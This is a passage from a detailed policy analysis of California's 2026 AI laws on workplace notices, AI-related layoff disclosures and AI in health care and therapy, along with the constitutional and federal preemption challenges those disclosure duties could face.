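Newsom vetoed SB 7, McNerney's earlier bill, partly because of its notice requirements. The National Law Review quoted his complaint that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools." He also objected that it failed "to directly address incidents of misuse." Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) reports that he said forthcoming privacy regulations "partially covered" some uses of AI by employers.

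The table compares the text in LegiScan's *CA SB7* (2025) with the law he signed.

| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to current workers before use | At least 30 days before an employer first used a system | None |
| Notice to new workers | Within 30 days of hiring | None |
| Notice to job applicants | On receiving the application, if the employer used a system to choose among applicants | None |
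| List of systems in use | Required | Not required |
| Notice after a decision based mainly on a system | Required | Required, and must confirm that a human corroborated the output |
| Customer ratings as a system's main input | Banned | Not banned |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | On the employer, once the state shows that it used a system |

SB 7's advance notice requirement covered decisions about pay, schedules, training, promotion and other matters. A restaurant that used software to plan shifts would have had to tell its waiters what kinds of data the software used, where the data came from and who made the software. Such scheduling software is a good example of the "innocuous tools" Newsom had in mind. Under SB 947, the restaurant owes its waiters notice only if it fires or disciplines one of them mainly because of a system's output.

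That change almost completely answers Newsom's objection to the notices. SB 947 also addresses misuse more directly than SB 7 did, by barring employers from using output they cannot corroborate. SB 7 required only that a human review the output and any other relevant information.

SB 947 does less to address Newsom's complaint about broad restrictions. It keeps SB 7's ban on sole reliance and, word for word, its definition of an automated decision system, and it adds a rule on proof that puts a new burden on employers. But it also drops the limit on customer ratings, which gives employers more freedom. Valley Home could fire an agent mainly because software gave her low marks for customer satisfaction, then corroborate the result with the customer reviews behind those marks.

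Workers lose the most from the lack of advance notice. The Fresno agent learns how the system used her calls only after she has lost her job because of it, when she can no longer change how she works or challenge the measure. She may still get earlier notice under the privacy agency's regulations on automated decisions, which SB 947 leaves in force for businesses covered by the state's main privacy law.

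### Employers' objections to SB 947

CalChamber welcomed the veto of SB 7, criticizing the bill's "sweeping approach" and saying business leaders were ready to work on a "thoughtful, targeted approach" instead. SB 947 was more targeted, but CalChamber opposed both it and SB 951. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported that CalChamber cited compliance costs and potential penalties.

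The California Farm Bureau's *Farm Bureau-Opposed Employment Technology Bills Advance* (2026) objected that SB 947 would regulate "many low-risk workforce management tools." The bill's definition does cover many such tools, but its notice requirement is much narrower because it depends on what the employer does with a tool. For example, a farm can use software to assign crews to fields without sending anyone a notice.

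The objection is stronger for simple attendance programs. Suppose an employer gives workers a point each time they are late and fires them at eight points. Software that counts the points might be an automated decision system because it produces a score, or it might fall under the exemption for calculators. The employer would be wise to have a manager check the time records and to send the notice anyway, which would cost far less than a dispute.

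The unions' main argument was that software already makes these decisions. A coalition supporting AB 1898 wrote in a letter that more than one in five managers let AI make final decisions without human input. The quoted part of the letter gives no source for that figure, so the figure is weak evidence of how many dismissals SB 947 will affect.

### The advance notice that failed

AB 1898 would have revived and broadened SB 7's advance notice requirement. The California Federation of Labor Unions and the Teamsters sponsored both AB 1898 and SB 947, in effect dividing SB 7's ideas between two bills.

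The last version of the bill in GovBuddy's *AB 1898* (2026) would have required employers to tell workers about a workplace AI tool at least 90 days before first using it, or by February 1, 2027, if the tool was already in use. The bill covered surveillance tools as well as automated decision systems. The notice would have had to include each tool's purpose, the worker data it collected, the job roles with access to that data and any quotas it set. Starting in 2028, employers would also have had to give workers an annual list of all their AI tools and describe which jobs or tasks the new ones would automate.

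This notice could have been more useful to the Fresno agent than the one in SB 947. Before the software scored any of her calls, she would have known that it used them and that the results could affect decisions about disciplining or firing her. She would also have known what could happen if she missed any quota the software set.

Supporters argued that most workers did not know how employers monitored them. They cited a 2025 ExpressVPN study in which only 22% of workers knew when their employers were monitoring them. ExpressVPN sells privacy software, so it has an interest in such findings.

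The coalition led by CalChamber replied that the bill would require endless notices. It pointed out that the definitions could include basic scheduling software and workers would get a notice even if a tool affected them only indirectly. Local governments worried about notices for security cameras, key cards and messaging programs such as Slack. The bill covered these only if they used AI, but many ordinary programs now do, so the objection was strong.

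Assemblymember Nick Schultz, the bill's author, made several concessions in March. He removed a rule that barred employers from using a tool until affected workers signed the notice, which would have let workers block the tool by refusing to sign. He also removed a duty to disclose the tool's "analysis and calculations." The privacy committee passed the bill 10–3, but its staff warned that the volume of notices might still trouble "at least one crucial stakeholder," and quoted Newsom's SB 7 veto.

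AB 1898 never reached Newsom. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Unofficial Results May 14 2026* (2026) lists the bill as "Hold in committee" and gives no reason. RCRC's *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 1,000 Bills* (2026) describes the bills that the committee held that day as "effectively dead" for the session. RCRC, an association of rural counties, had opposed AB 1898.

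### What a layoff notice must include

A state law known as Cal-WARN already required employers to warn workers about large layoffs. It covers workplaces that have employed at least 75 people in the past 12 months. Employers must give 60 days' written notice before they lay off 50 or more employees within 30 days, shut down a workplace, or move it at least 100 miles away. The notice goes to the affected employees, the Employment Development Department, the local workforce board, and the chief elected officials of the city and county.

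SB 951 adds information to that notice when AI or other automated technology caused the job losses "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating positions. Suppose Valley Home's chatbot, Maya, takes over much of the call center's work, and the company lays off 60 of its 200 agents on June 1, 2027. The company attributes 40 of the layoffs to the chatbot and 20 to falling sales. It must send the notice by April 2 and include these additions, which come from the bill's final text on GovBuddy.

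| What the notice must add | Example |
|---|---|
| A fixed statement at the top | "This notice is for a technology displacement" |
| Number, occupation and location of the layoffs substantially due to automation | 40 customer service agents, Fresno |
| Job functions that the technology will automate | Answering questions about deliveries and returns |
| Category or type of technology | Customer service chatbot |

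The notice does not have to name the chatbot's developer. According to the California Legislature, Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, the bill's author, agreed in May to limit what employers had to disclose about their AI tools.

SB 951 does not give workers more notice or money. The bill Reyes introduced would have required 90 days' notice and applied to layoffs of 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings*. The final law kept Cal-WARN's existing thresholds and deadline. This makes CalChamber's complaint about compliance costs less persuasive, since employers only have to add information to a notice they must already send. The main new cost is working out how many jobs the technology replaced.

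Employers planning layoffs early next year may not have to disclose even that. For a layoff on March 1, 2027, the 60-day notice is due on December 31, 2026, the day before SB 951 takes effect. An employer that sends its notice by then probably does not have to include the new information.

### How an employer judges the cause

SB 951 does not define "substantial part" or tell employers how to measure it. A sensible test is whether the company would have cut the same jobs without the technology. Valley Home could compare the number of customers its agents served before and after Maya took over, and estimate how much of the drop came from lower sales. Its budget might be better evidence, because if executives approved the chatbot to save 40 salaries, the company would struggle to blame the economy for those layoffs.

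The June version covered only layoffs of 50 or more workers caused "in whole" by AI or other automation (Thomson Reuters, 2026). Valley Home would have had nothing to disclose under that version, because falling sales caused some of its layoffs. Few large layoffs have only one cause, so the June version would have had little effect.

Even the final test leaves out some layoffs that people might blame on AI. If a company lays off 60 people to pay for new AI computers, the test doesn't count them because the technology has not replaced or automated their positions. A company can also avoid the notice by laying off 45 people in February and another 45 in April, because fewer than 50 layoffs fall within any 30-day period.

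Employers have reasons to understate AI's role. A notice headed "technology displacement" could anger customers and unions, and the department must publish a summary of it online. SB 951 does not require the department to check employers' explanations. Employers that fail to give notice under Cal-WARN face a penalty of up to $500 a day, but it is unclear whether the penalty applies to an employer that sends a notice on time without the AI information.

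The department must also post a statewide summary every quarter. These figures could be the first regular state count of layoffs that California employers attribute to automation. They will reflect only what employers admit and will miss smaller layoffs, so a low number would be poor evidence that AI is eliminating few jobs.

The department's required report on hiring may not fill the gap. SB 951 lists four possible subjects: a future notice requirement for employers that stop hiring because of AI, trends in demand for workers, businesses' use of AI, and existing research. The report has to cover only "one or more" of them, so the department could comply by summarizing published studies.

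## Disclosure in health care, and the two health bills vetoed

Newsom signed two of the four bills on AI in health care that reached him, AB 1979 and SB 503, and vetoed AB 2575 and SB 903. Of the four, only SB 903, on psychotherapy, clearly would have required anyone to tell patients about AI. It would have been the eighth disclosure bill, in addition to the seven he signed. For disclosure, patients still depend mainly on AB 3030, a 2024 law that requires a notice on some AI-written messages.

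### The notice patients already get

AB 3030 applies to health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices. If one of them uses generative AI to write or speak to a patient about clinical information, it must disclose that AI generated the communication and explain how to contact a human, according to the legislative digest in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). The law exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. Appointment reminders and bills also don't need a notice because they are not clinical information.

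The exemption for reviewed messages makes sense if the doctor reads the AI draft carefully and corrects mistakes. But a patient who gets a message without a notice can't tell whether the doctor wrote it, studied an AI draft or only glanced at one.

AB 3030 also covers only communications, not the decisions behind them. If a doctor gets a diagnosis from an AI tool and tells the patient the diagnosis herself, the law does not require her to mention the tool.

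### What the signed bills add

AB 1979, which contains no disclosure duty, requires the same kinds of facilities and offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed providers can use their own judgment when an AI tool informs a patient's care. The facilities and offices also may not let AI independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or let it direct unlicensed staff in performing one. A tool may therefore suggest a diagnosis, but a licensed professional has to make it.

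Legislators softened this rule. A draft reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) would have required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on a tool's output. The final law requires only that the provider be able to disagree with the output. A doctor who accepts every recommendation without thinking might commit malpractice, but her clinic would not clearly violate AB 1979.

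The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), and the board was neutral. The hospitals were also neutral after the amendments, according to the California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026). The licensing boards will enforce the law. The Medical Board can act against a physician who violates it, and a licensing board can seek a court order if a violation amounts to practicing a health profession without a license.

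AB 1979 also extends California's medical privacy law to businesses that offer health care chatbots. These businesses generally may not sell a user's medical information, such as symptoms described to a chatbot, or use it for marketing. This extension does not require them to tell users anything about the AI.

Under SB 503, developers and deployers of clinical decision tools must make reasonable efforts to identify systems with known or foreseeable risks of biased effects, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). Governor Newsom's announcement mentions only developers and describes their duty as taking reasonable steps to reduce bias. Neither summary mentions a duty to tell clinicians, patients or the state about any bias that developers or deployers find.

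ATA Action (2026), which lobbies for telehealth companies, asked Newsom on September 4 to veto SB 503, but he signed it.

### One visit to a clinic

In February 2027, a man with dark skin shows his doctor a spot on the sole of his foot. The clinic's AI tool analyzes a photograph and suggests that the spot is a harmless mole. The doctor suspects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and orders a biopsy. A week later, the clinic's AI system writes the patient a message explaining the result.

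The table shows what AB 1979 and AB 3030 require the clinic to tell him about its use of AI.

| Step | What the clinic must tell the patient about AI |
|---|---|
| The tool recommends a diagnosis | Nothing |
| The doctor rejects the recommendation | Nothing |
| AI writes the message, and the clinic sends it without review | That AI generated it, and how to contact a human |
| AI writes the message, and the doctor reviews it before the clinic sends it | Nothing |

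The doctor sees the tool's recommendation, but AB 1979 does not require the clinic to explain how the tool reached it or how often the tool is wrong. If the developer trained the tool mostly on photographs of light skin, SB 503 should give both the developer and the clinic reason to look for that problem, but the doctor may never learn what they found. Neither AB 1979 nor AB 3030 requires the clinic to report any part of the visit to the state.

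If the doctor had accepted the recommendation, the patient would have gone home believing she had examined the spot and found it harmless, and he might never have learned that software suggested the diagnosis. That omission matters more than the missing notice on a reviewed message, because a patient who knew about the tool could have asked for a second opinion.

### AB 2575 and the right to overrule a tool

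An earlier version of AB 2575 would have given doctors more information. The California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026) describes the April 23 draft, which would have required health facilities and medical offices to make disclosures to anyone who used a clinical decision tool or saw its output. They would have had to include a notice that workers providing direct care could override the tool when their judgment, the standard of care or the law called for it.

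In talking points titled *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575*, the California Hospital Association argued that the disclosures would "provide little useful information but create significant work for hospitals." It added that some of the required data did not apply to older AI systems. That is a fair complaint about the details, but a doctor deciding whether to trust an AI tool's diagnosis would probably want to know the tool's limits.

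Near the end of the session, Capitol Weekly still described the bill as including transparency rules. The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) omits these rules, although the site's summary still describes them.

The final bill had two main parts. The first would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker providing direct patient care "solely" for deciding to override or rely on a tool. Suppose an AI system warns that a hospital patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. His nurse examines him, disagrees and does not start the recommended treatment. If the hospital disciplined her only for overriding the warning, the bill would have let her complain to the Labor Commissioner.

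AB 1979 gives her less protection. If the hospital punished her, that might show it had not taken reasonable steps to protect her independent judgment, but the law does not expressly let her file a labor complaint.

The second part of AB 2575 would have barred the developer of an AI tool from arguing in court that a doctor's failure to override the tool was a "superseding cause," meaning a later event that ends an earlier party's liability. If the doctor in the clinic had followed the tool and missed the melanoma, and the patient had sued the developer, the developer could still have argued that the doctor shared the blame.

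This part would have encouraged disclosure without requiring it. A developer could have defended itself with evidence that it took reasonable precautions, such as clearly warning the clinic about the tool's known risks and limitations. That would have given developers a reason to put those warnings in writing, but no reason to pass them on to patients.

Nurses and hospitals disagreed about who needed protection. National Nurses United (2026) argued that the bill would stop companies from "being able to scapegoat a human health care worker" who had used their tools. Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, said most Californians wanted "their nurse—not a robot—making the final call."

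The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter to senators dated August 18, argued that health care providers use AI only to assist with care, not to make decisions. If so, hospitals should rarely need to punish anyone for overriding a tool. But the hospitals' talking points also raised a harder case, in which a clinician wrongly ignores an accurate safety alert and a patient is harmed.

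After the veto, the California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* described the bill as prohibiting hospitals from taking action against such a worker "even when a patient is harmed." That overstates the final text. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care, and a hospital could have disciplined a nurse who did not.

The hospitals had a better argument about their own policies. Workers generally had to follow an employer's written procedures, but the bill made an exception for any policy requiring them to accept a tool's output. Even if a hospital's sepsis alerts had saved lives, it could not have relied on a rule that nurses must always act on them. It would have had to prove that a nurse's decision not to act on an alert was poor care, which takes more evidence than proving she broke a rule.

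### SB 903 and AI in therapy

SB 903 would have required therapists, clinics and companies to tell patients before using AI to record or transcribe therapy sessions. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), they would also have had to explain the tool's specific purpose and get the patient's consent.

For example, a therapist might have told a patient, "I'd like to use AI to transcribe our sessions and draft my notes." The patient could have consented aloud or in writing, and the therapist would have had to document that consent. Accepting a general terms-of-use agreement would not have counted. The patient could have refused, or withdrawn consent later, and refusing would not have affected their right to care.

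SB 903's disclosure duty did not cover every use of AI in therapy. A therapist who typed her own notes and asked an AI tool to suggest a diagnosis would have had to review and approve the suggestion, but not tell the patient about it. The bill's digest describes a broader duty that also covered using AI to screen people for therapy, but the operative text requires notice and consent only when AI records or transcribes the screening.

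Most of the bill restricted what AI could do. It would have barred AI from making therapeutic decisions, detecting emotions or producing treatment plans unless a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result. AI could have conducted therapy without that review only if the US Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared it for that use and it complied with federal health privacy law. The bill would also have banned advertising for therapy provided through a companion chatbot.

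SB 903 did not prohibit layoffs, although news reports described it as a ban on replacing mental health workers with AI. A clinic could have used AI for scheduling, billing and records, and employed fewer people, as long as licensed professionals remained responsible for treatment.

According to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, nearly a third of Californians live in areas without enough mental health providers, and more people were turning to chatbots. Padilla saw this as a reason to protect people from unqualified software. The shortage is also a reason to worry about restricting tools that might help people who cannot find a therapist, although the bill did allow tools with federal clearance.

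In April, the California Hospital Association's *SB 903 (Padilla, D-San Deigo)* listed the association's position on an early version of the bill as "oppose unless amended." By the end of the session, the Assembly had passed the bill 74–1 and the Senate had passed it 40–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

The veto leaves therapy patients with some protection. California's wiretapping law generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded. But patients can consent to a recording without being told that AI will transcribe it or why. AB 3030 may not help either, because it covers physicians' offices but does not mention those of psychologists or other therapists in private practice.

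### Whether Newsom objected to disclosure

The bill records list both vetoes but not Newsom's reasons, and the California Hospital Association's page lists his message on AB 2575 but doesn't summarize it. The text of the bills offers some clues about whether he vetoed them over disclosure.

Newsom's objection to AB 2575 almost certainly did not concern disclosure, because legislators had already removed the disclosure duties. He also signed AB 1979, which supports the same general principle that clinicians should use their own judgment. AB 2575 would have added a ban on retaliation and a limit on defenses in lawsuits, so his objection probably concerned one or both of these.

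It is less certain whether disclosure was a reason for the veto of SB 903, which did contain a disclosure duty. Newsom had complained about excessive notices when he vetoed SB 7, the 2025 workplace bill. But SB 903's notice applied to a specific and unusually private use of AI, and he had signed AB 3030's broader notice for patients in 2024. The bill's restrictions on AI in treatment are a likelier reason for the veto, because they would have changed providers' practices much more than the notice.

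The statements from two union leaders, Lorena Gonzalez and the nurses' president, do not settle the matter, because both were already in the version at Lost Coast Outpost, which Johnson wrote before the vetoes were known. Johnson quoted Gonzalez as saying, "We still have work to do, especially to regulate AI in healthcare," which sounds like a response to the vetoes.

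## Whether courts or Congress could undo the duties

Opponents of the 2026 laws could ask courts to strike them down, arguing mainly that California may not force companies to speak, or they could ask Congress to override them. No challenge to SB 1000 or AB 2713 appears to have become public by early December 2026, and Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI rules. The duties on platforms look more vulnerable than those on developers because federal law gives platforms an extra defense.

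### The tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a company's choice to stay silent as well as its speech, so a state needs a good reason to require a disclosure. The test a court applies determines how strong that reason must be.

| Test | When courts apply it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer*, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case on a lawyer's advertisements | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The disclosure is justified and not unduly burdensome |
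| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

States often win under *Zauderer* and usually lose under strict scrutiny, so the outcome depends largely on whether a disclosure counts as commercial speech. Advertisements are the clearest example, but the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California, also includes some disclosures that don't sell anything. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (Koh, 2025), it upheld an Oregon law requiring drug companies to report price information to the state.

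The same court ruled more clearly on November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about California's climate disclosure laws. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that a divided panel treated reports on emissions from a company's own operations as commercial speech. The panel compared the reports to product warnings and found that the reporting requirement would probably survive intermediate scrutiny.

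But the panel held that reports on emissions from suppliers and customers were too remote from the company's own business to be commercial speech, and that requiring them would probably fail strict scrutiny. It reached the same result on SB 261, a separate law that requires companies to assess their climate-related financial risks. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected that such assessments force companies to make predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject.

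The panel credited studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. But it rejected California's claim that the law would prevent misleading speech, because the state had not shown that companies routinely misled people. California would need similar evidence to defend its AI laws.

*Sanchez* is not a final ruling. The panel decided only whether the challengers were likely to win, and either side could ask the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

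### How California's earlier disclosure laws fared

California has lost in court when a disclosure law required a company to take a position on a controversial subject. AB 587, a 2022 law, made social media companies report to the attorney general on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. *X Mounts Legal Challenge Against Yet Another California Law*, a statement from the technology trade group NetChoice, called it a censorship law "disguised as a transparency law." In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that these reports were not commercial speech and that the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny. California settled the case in 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

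AB 2839 barred people from distributing certain deceptive election content and allowed satire only with a label. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law. The label had to be at least as large as any other text in the video, and federal judge John Mendez found that it would have filled Kohls's whole screen. He blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025.

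SB 1000 avoids that problem because viewers do not see its mark, so it cannot obscure a joke. Legislators also removed a possible target for a lawsuit when they deleted the duty to offer a visible label, though that label was much easier to defend than the one in AB 2839 because it was optional for users.

### The pending case on training data

The most important case for the 2026 laws challenges AB 2013, the law on training data summaries. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's complaint that the law is a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime."

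On March 4, 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasoned that the summaries are probably commercial speech because they help people choose among AI models. He was inclined to think they also met the *Zauderer* standard, but he applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases on misleading advertisements.

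Bernal found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, since evidence might show that the summaries were of little use to consumers or that the law required more than necessary. But a company that wants a court to block a law before trial has to show that it is likely to win.

xAI appealed, calling the ruling "flawed from top to bottom," as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. The Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The district court has paused its own proceedings in the meantime, and developers must still publish the summaries.

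xAI's best argument is that California's theory has no obvious limit. Almost any fact about a company might interest some customer, so a state that may demand whatever helps people compare products could demand nearly anything. AB 2013 makes the problem worse because its list of 12 topics is not exhaustive. At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends.

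California's best answer is that courts protect commercial speech largely because it informs listeners, and accurate facts about a product also inform them. In July the state's lawyers called the summaries "classic commercial speech," according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, which usually defends speakers, also supports the state. Its brief, described in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that a few large companies control what the public knows about AI systems and that transparency laws can loosen that control.

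*Sanchez*, published nine days before the hearing, probably helps California because a training data summary describes the developer's own work. But it does not settle the case, since xAI also argues that the law is too vague and takes its trade secrets without compensation.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could reach far beyond training data. How far would depend on the court's reasoning. A ruling based on trade secrets would hardly affect SB 1000, because Levee Labs reveals no secret when it names its own image generator in a file. But a ruling that facts about an AI product are not commercial speech would threaten most of the 2026 laws.

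### Four disclosures compared

No court has ruled on the four duties below, so the last column is an estimate based on the earlier cases.

| Disclosure | California's best argument | Challengers' best argument | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot notice (AB 1609) | It corrects a likely deception during a sale | The company must guess what customers believe | Low |
| Hidden mark (SB 1000) | It gives facts about the developer's own product | It attaches to art and politics, even when nobody is selling anything | Fairly low |
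| Layoff notice (SB 951) | It gives facts about the employer's own workforce | The employer must name a disputed cause | Moderate |
| Advertising label (SB 1050) | Advertisements are commercial speech | It applies to ads that mislead nobody | Moderate |

The chatbot notice is the easiest to defend. It is short, and Valley Home owes it only if Maya is likely to mislead a reasonable customer, a condition close to the original purpose of *Zauderer*.

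The hidden mark is just as factual, but it is harder to classify as commercial speech. If a user made a political cartoon with Levee Image, the company's mark would stay with the cartoon wherever people shared it, and neither would propose a sale. California would reply that the mark is like a serial number on a typewriter, which identifies the machine without changing what anyone writes on it.

That reply applies better to a company with paying customers than to a hobbyist who gives away a modified generator, because Bernal's reasoning depended on a market in which people choose among AI models. Such a hobbyist might therefore make a stronger plaintiff than Google.

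A challenger could also argue that the marks do not achieve their purpose because forgers can remove them. California could respond by citing the tests of how well watermarks survive ordinary editing, and it does not have to prove that the law stops every forger.

SB 951 requires employers to disclose facts about their own operations, which helps its defense under *Sanchez*. The word "cause" is harder to defend because attributing 40 of Valley Home's layoffs to a chatbot takes judgment, and the notice must carry the heading "technology displacement." In *Sanchez*, the court stressed that the emissions rules did not require any company to "attribute culpability." An employer could argue that SB 951 does require this, and on a politically sensitive subject. California could answer that an employer's reason for eliminating a job is a fact about its own past decision, not a prediction or an opinion.

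SB 1050 has the opposite strengths. A refrigerator ad is clearly commercial speech, so strict scrutiny is unlikely, but the law's purpose could be challenged. If an AI voice reads accurate prices, the label doesn't prevent deception about the product. Bernal noted that "consumer curiosity" alone generally does not justify a disclosure. Protecting actors' jobs may be a substantial interest, but California would have to show that labels protect those jobs.

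The required wording could also be too burdensome for short ads. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked San Francisco's health warning on soda ads, partly because it took up 20% of the ad even though evidence suggested that a warning half that size would work. The spoken label would take up about 13% of Valley Home's radio spot. A court could exempt very short or plainly harmless ads without striking down the whole law.

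SB 1119's risk assessments are more vulnerable to a court challenge than any of these four disclosures. A companion chatbot operator must evaluate how its product could harm children, which requires predictions and value judgments like those in SB 261. The Ninth Circuit has rejected the risk assessments in California's earlier children's online safety law. The state could argue that SB 1119 differs because the operator judges its own chatbot's behavior, not other people's posts, and does not have to publish the assessment.

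### Platforms and Section 230

AB 2713 is harder to fit into *Sanchez* because the facts a platform must display come from someone else's file. Riverfront could compare the notice on the flood clip to a report on a supplier's emissions. California would reply that Riverfront only has to repeat what the file contains, whereas companies reporting on their suppliers had to collect or estimate data they did not have. Despite that difference, the comparison gives platforms a plausible argument for strict scrutiny.

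They also have an argument under Section 230, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws, including laws that only public prosecutors enforce.

In August 2025, Judge Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrode AB 2655, a California law on AI content that required large platforms to block some deceptive election content and label other content. He therefore did not need to decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment. X Corp. had argued that platforms would remove or label posts even in close cases to avoid liability, according to Law360's *X Sues To Block Calif.'s New Deepfake Political Ads Law*.

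AB 2713 requires much less of platforms. Riverfront would be liable for failing to show a notice, not for the content of the flood clip. But a notice beside a user's post is part of how the platform presents that post, and a platform could argue that choosing how to present a post is a publisher's decision.

The ban on removing provenance data could be challenged on similar grounds, since deciding what to cut from a file resembles editing. The argument is weaker when a program deletes metadata from every upload to save space, because nobody has exercised editorial judgment.

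The rule on hosting AI models looks more vulnerable than either platform duty. A site that offers other people's downloadable models can be liable for knowingly making one of them available, and making someone else's material available is what publishers do. The site would first have to persuade a court that a model counts as "information," which it probably could.

Section 230 is much less useful to developers. Levee Labs must write its hidden mark itself, so it cannot easily argue that someone else provided it.

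Even a platform with a good defense may have to litigate for years. In a case over social media addiction, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. If a trial judge refuses to dismiss a case under Section 230, the platform therefore usually has to wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. Platforms have a reason to sue first for an injunction, because they can appeal immediately if a judge refuses one.

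### What Trump's executive order can do

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides state laws that conflict with it, which lawyers call preemption. The president can issue an executive order instructing government lawyers to sue California or an agency to withhold money, but the order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law with regulations, but only if Congress has given them that power.

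President Trump signed an order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge laws that were "more than minimally burdensome," according to The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to identify "onerous" state laws, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The order told the department to look for laws that force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, so California's new laws are likely candidates for its list.

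On April 24 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. PPC Land (2026) described this as the first time the federal government had directly joined a case against a state AI law. Colorado then agreed not to enforce its law against xAI until the court ruled on a request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Federal involvement can therefore delay enforcement of a state law before any judge has found the law invalid.

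The federal complaint alleges that Colorado's law requires discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. That argument would not work well against California's disclosure laws, because a hidden mark or a chatbot notice is the same for everyone.

The order also directed the task force to argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Levee Labs could argue that it cannot practically mark pictures only for Californians, so the state is regulating its customers everywhere. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales that mostly affected farms in other states. Since then, challengers have usually needed to show that a state law favors local businesses, and SB 1000 treats a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco.

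The order has not stopped states from legislating. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning.

### Preemption in Congress

A federal statute would be a much greater threat to the duties than a court challenge, because Congress could override every 2026 law at once without proving that any of them violated the Constitution. So far it has declined to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

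In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a narrower draft. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models."

That wording would threaten AB 2013 most directly, since training is part of development. The effect on SB 1000 is less clear, because the law regulates a finished system's output but the developer has to build the marking into the system. The laws on chatbots, advertisements and dismissals would probably survive because they concern how businesses use AI.

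The main proposals before Congress in December would leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer, covers Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a federal regulator for the most advanced AI, and none has become law.

The best argument for a single federal rule is that state requirements are already diverging, and a small developer or advertiser may find it hard to follow 50 sets of rules. California already differs from Washington on visible labels and from New York on synthetic performers. But Congress has not written comparable rules, which is the best argument for keeping state laws. If Congress overrode California's laws without replacing them, a customer in Fresno would lose the right to know that Maya is software.

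A federal disclosure law would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits Congress as well as the states. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) discusses a bipartisan House bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for training data. If xAI wins on broad grounds in California, companies could cite the ruling against that bill.

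### When a challenge might come

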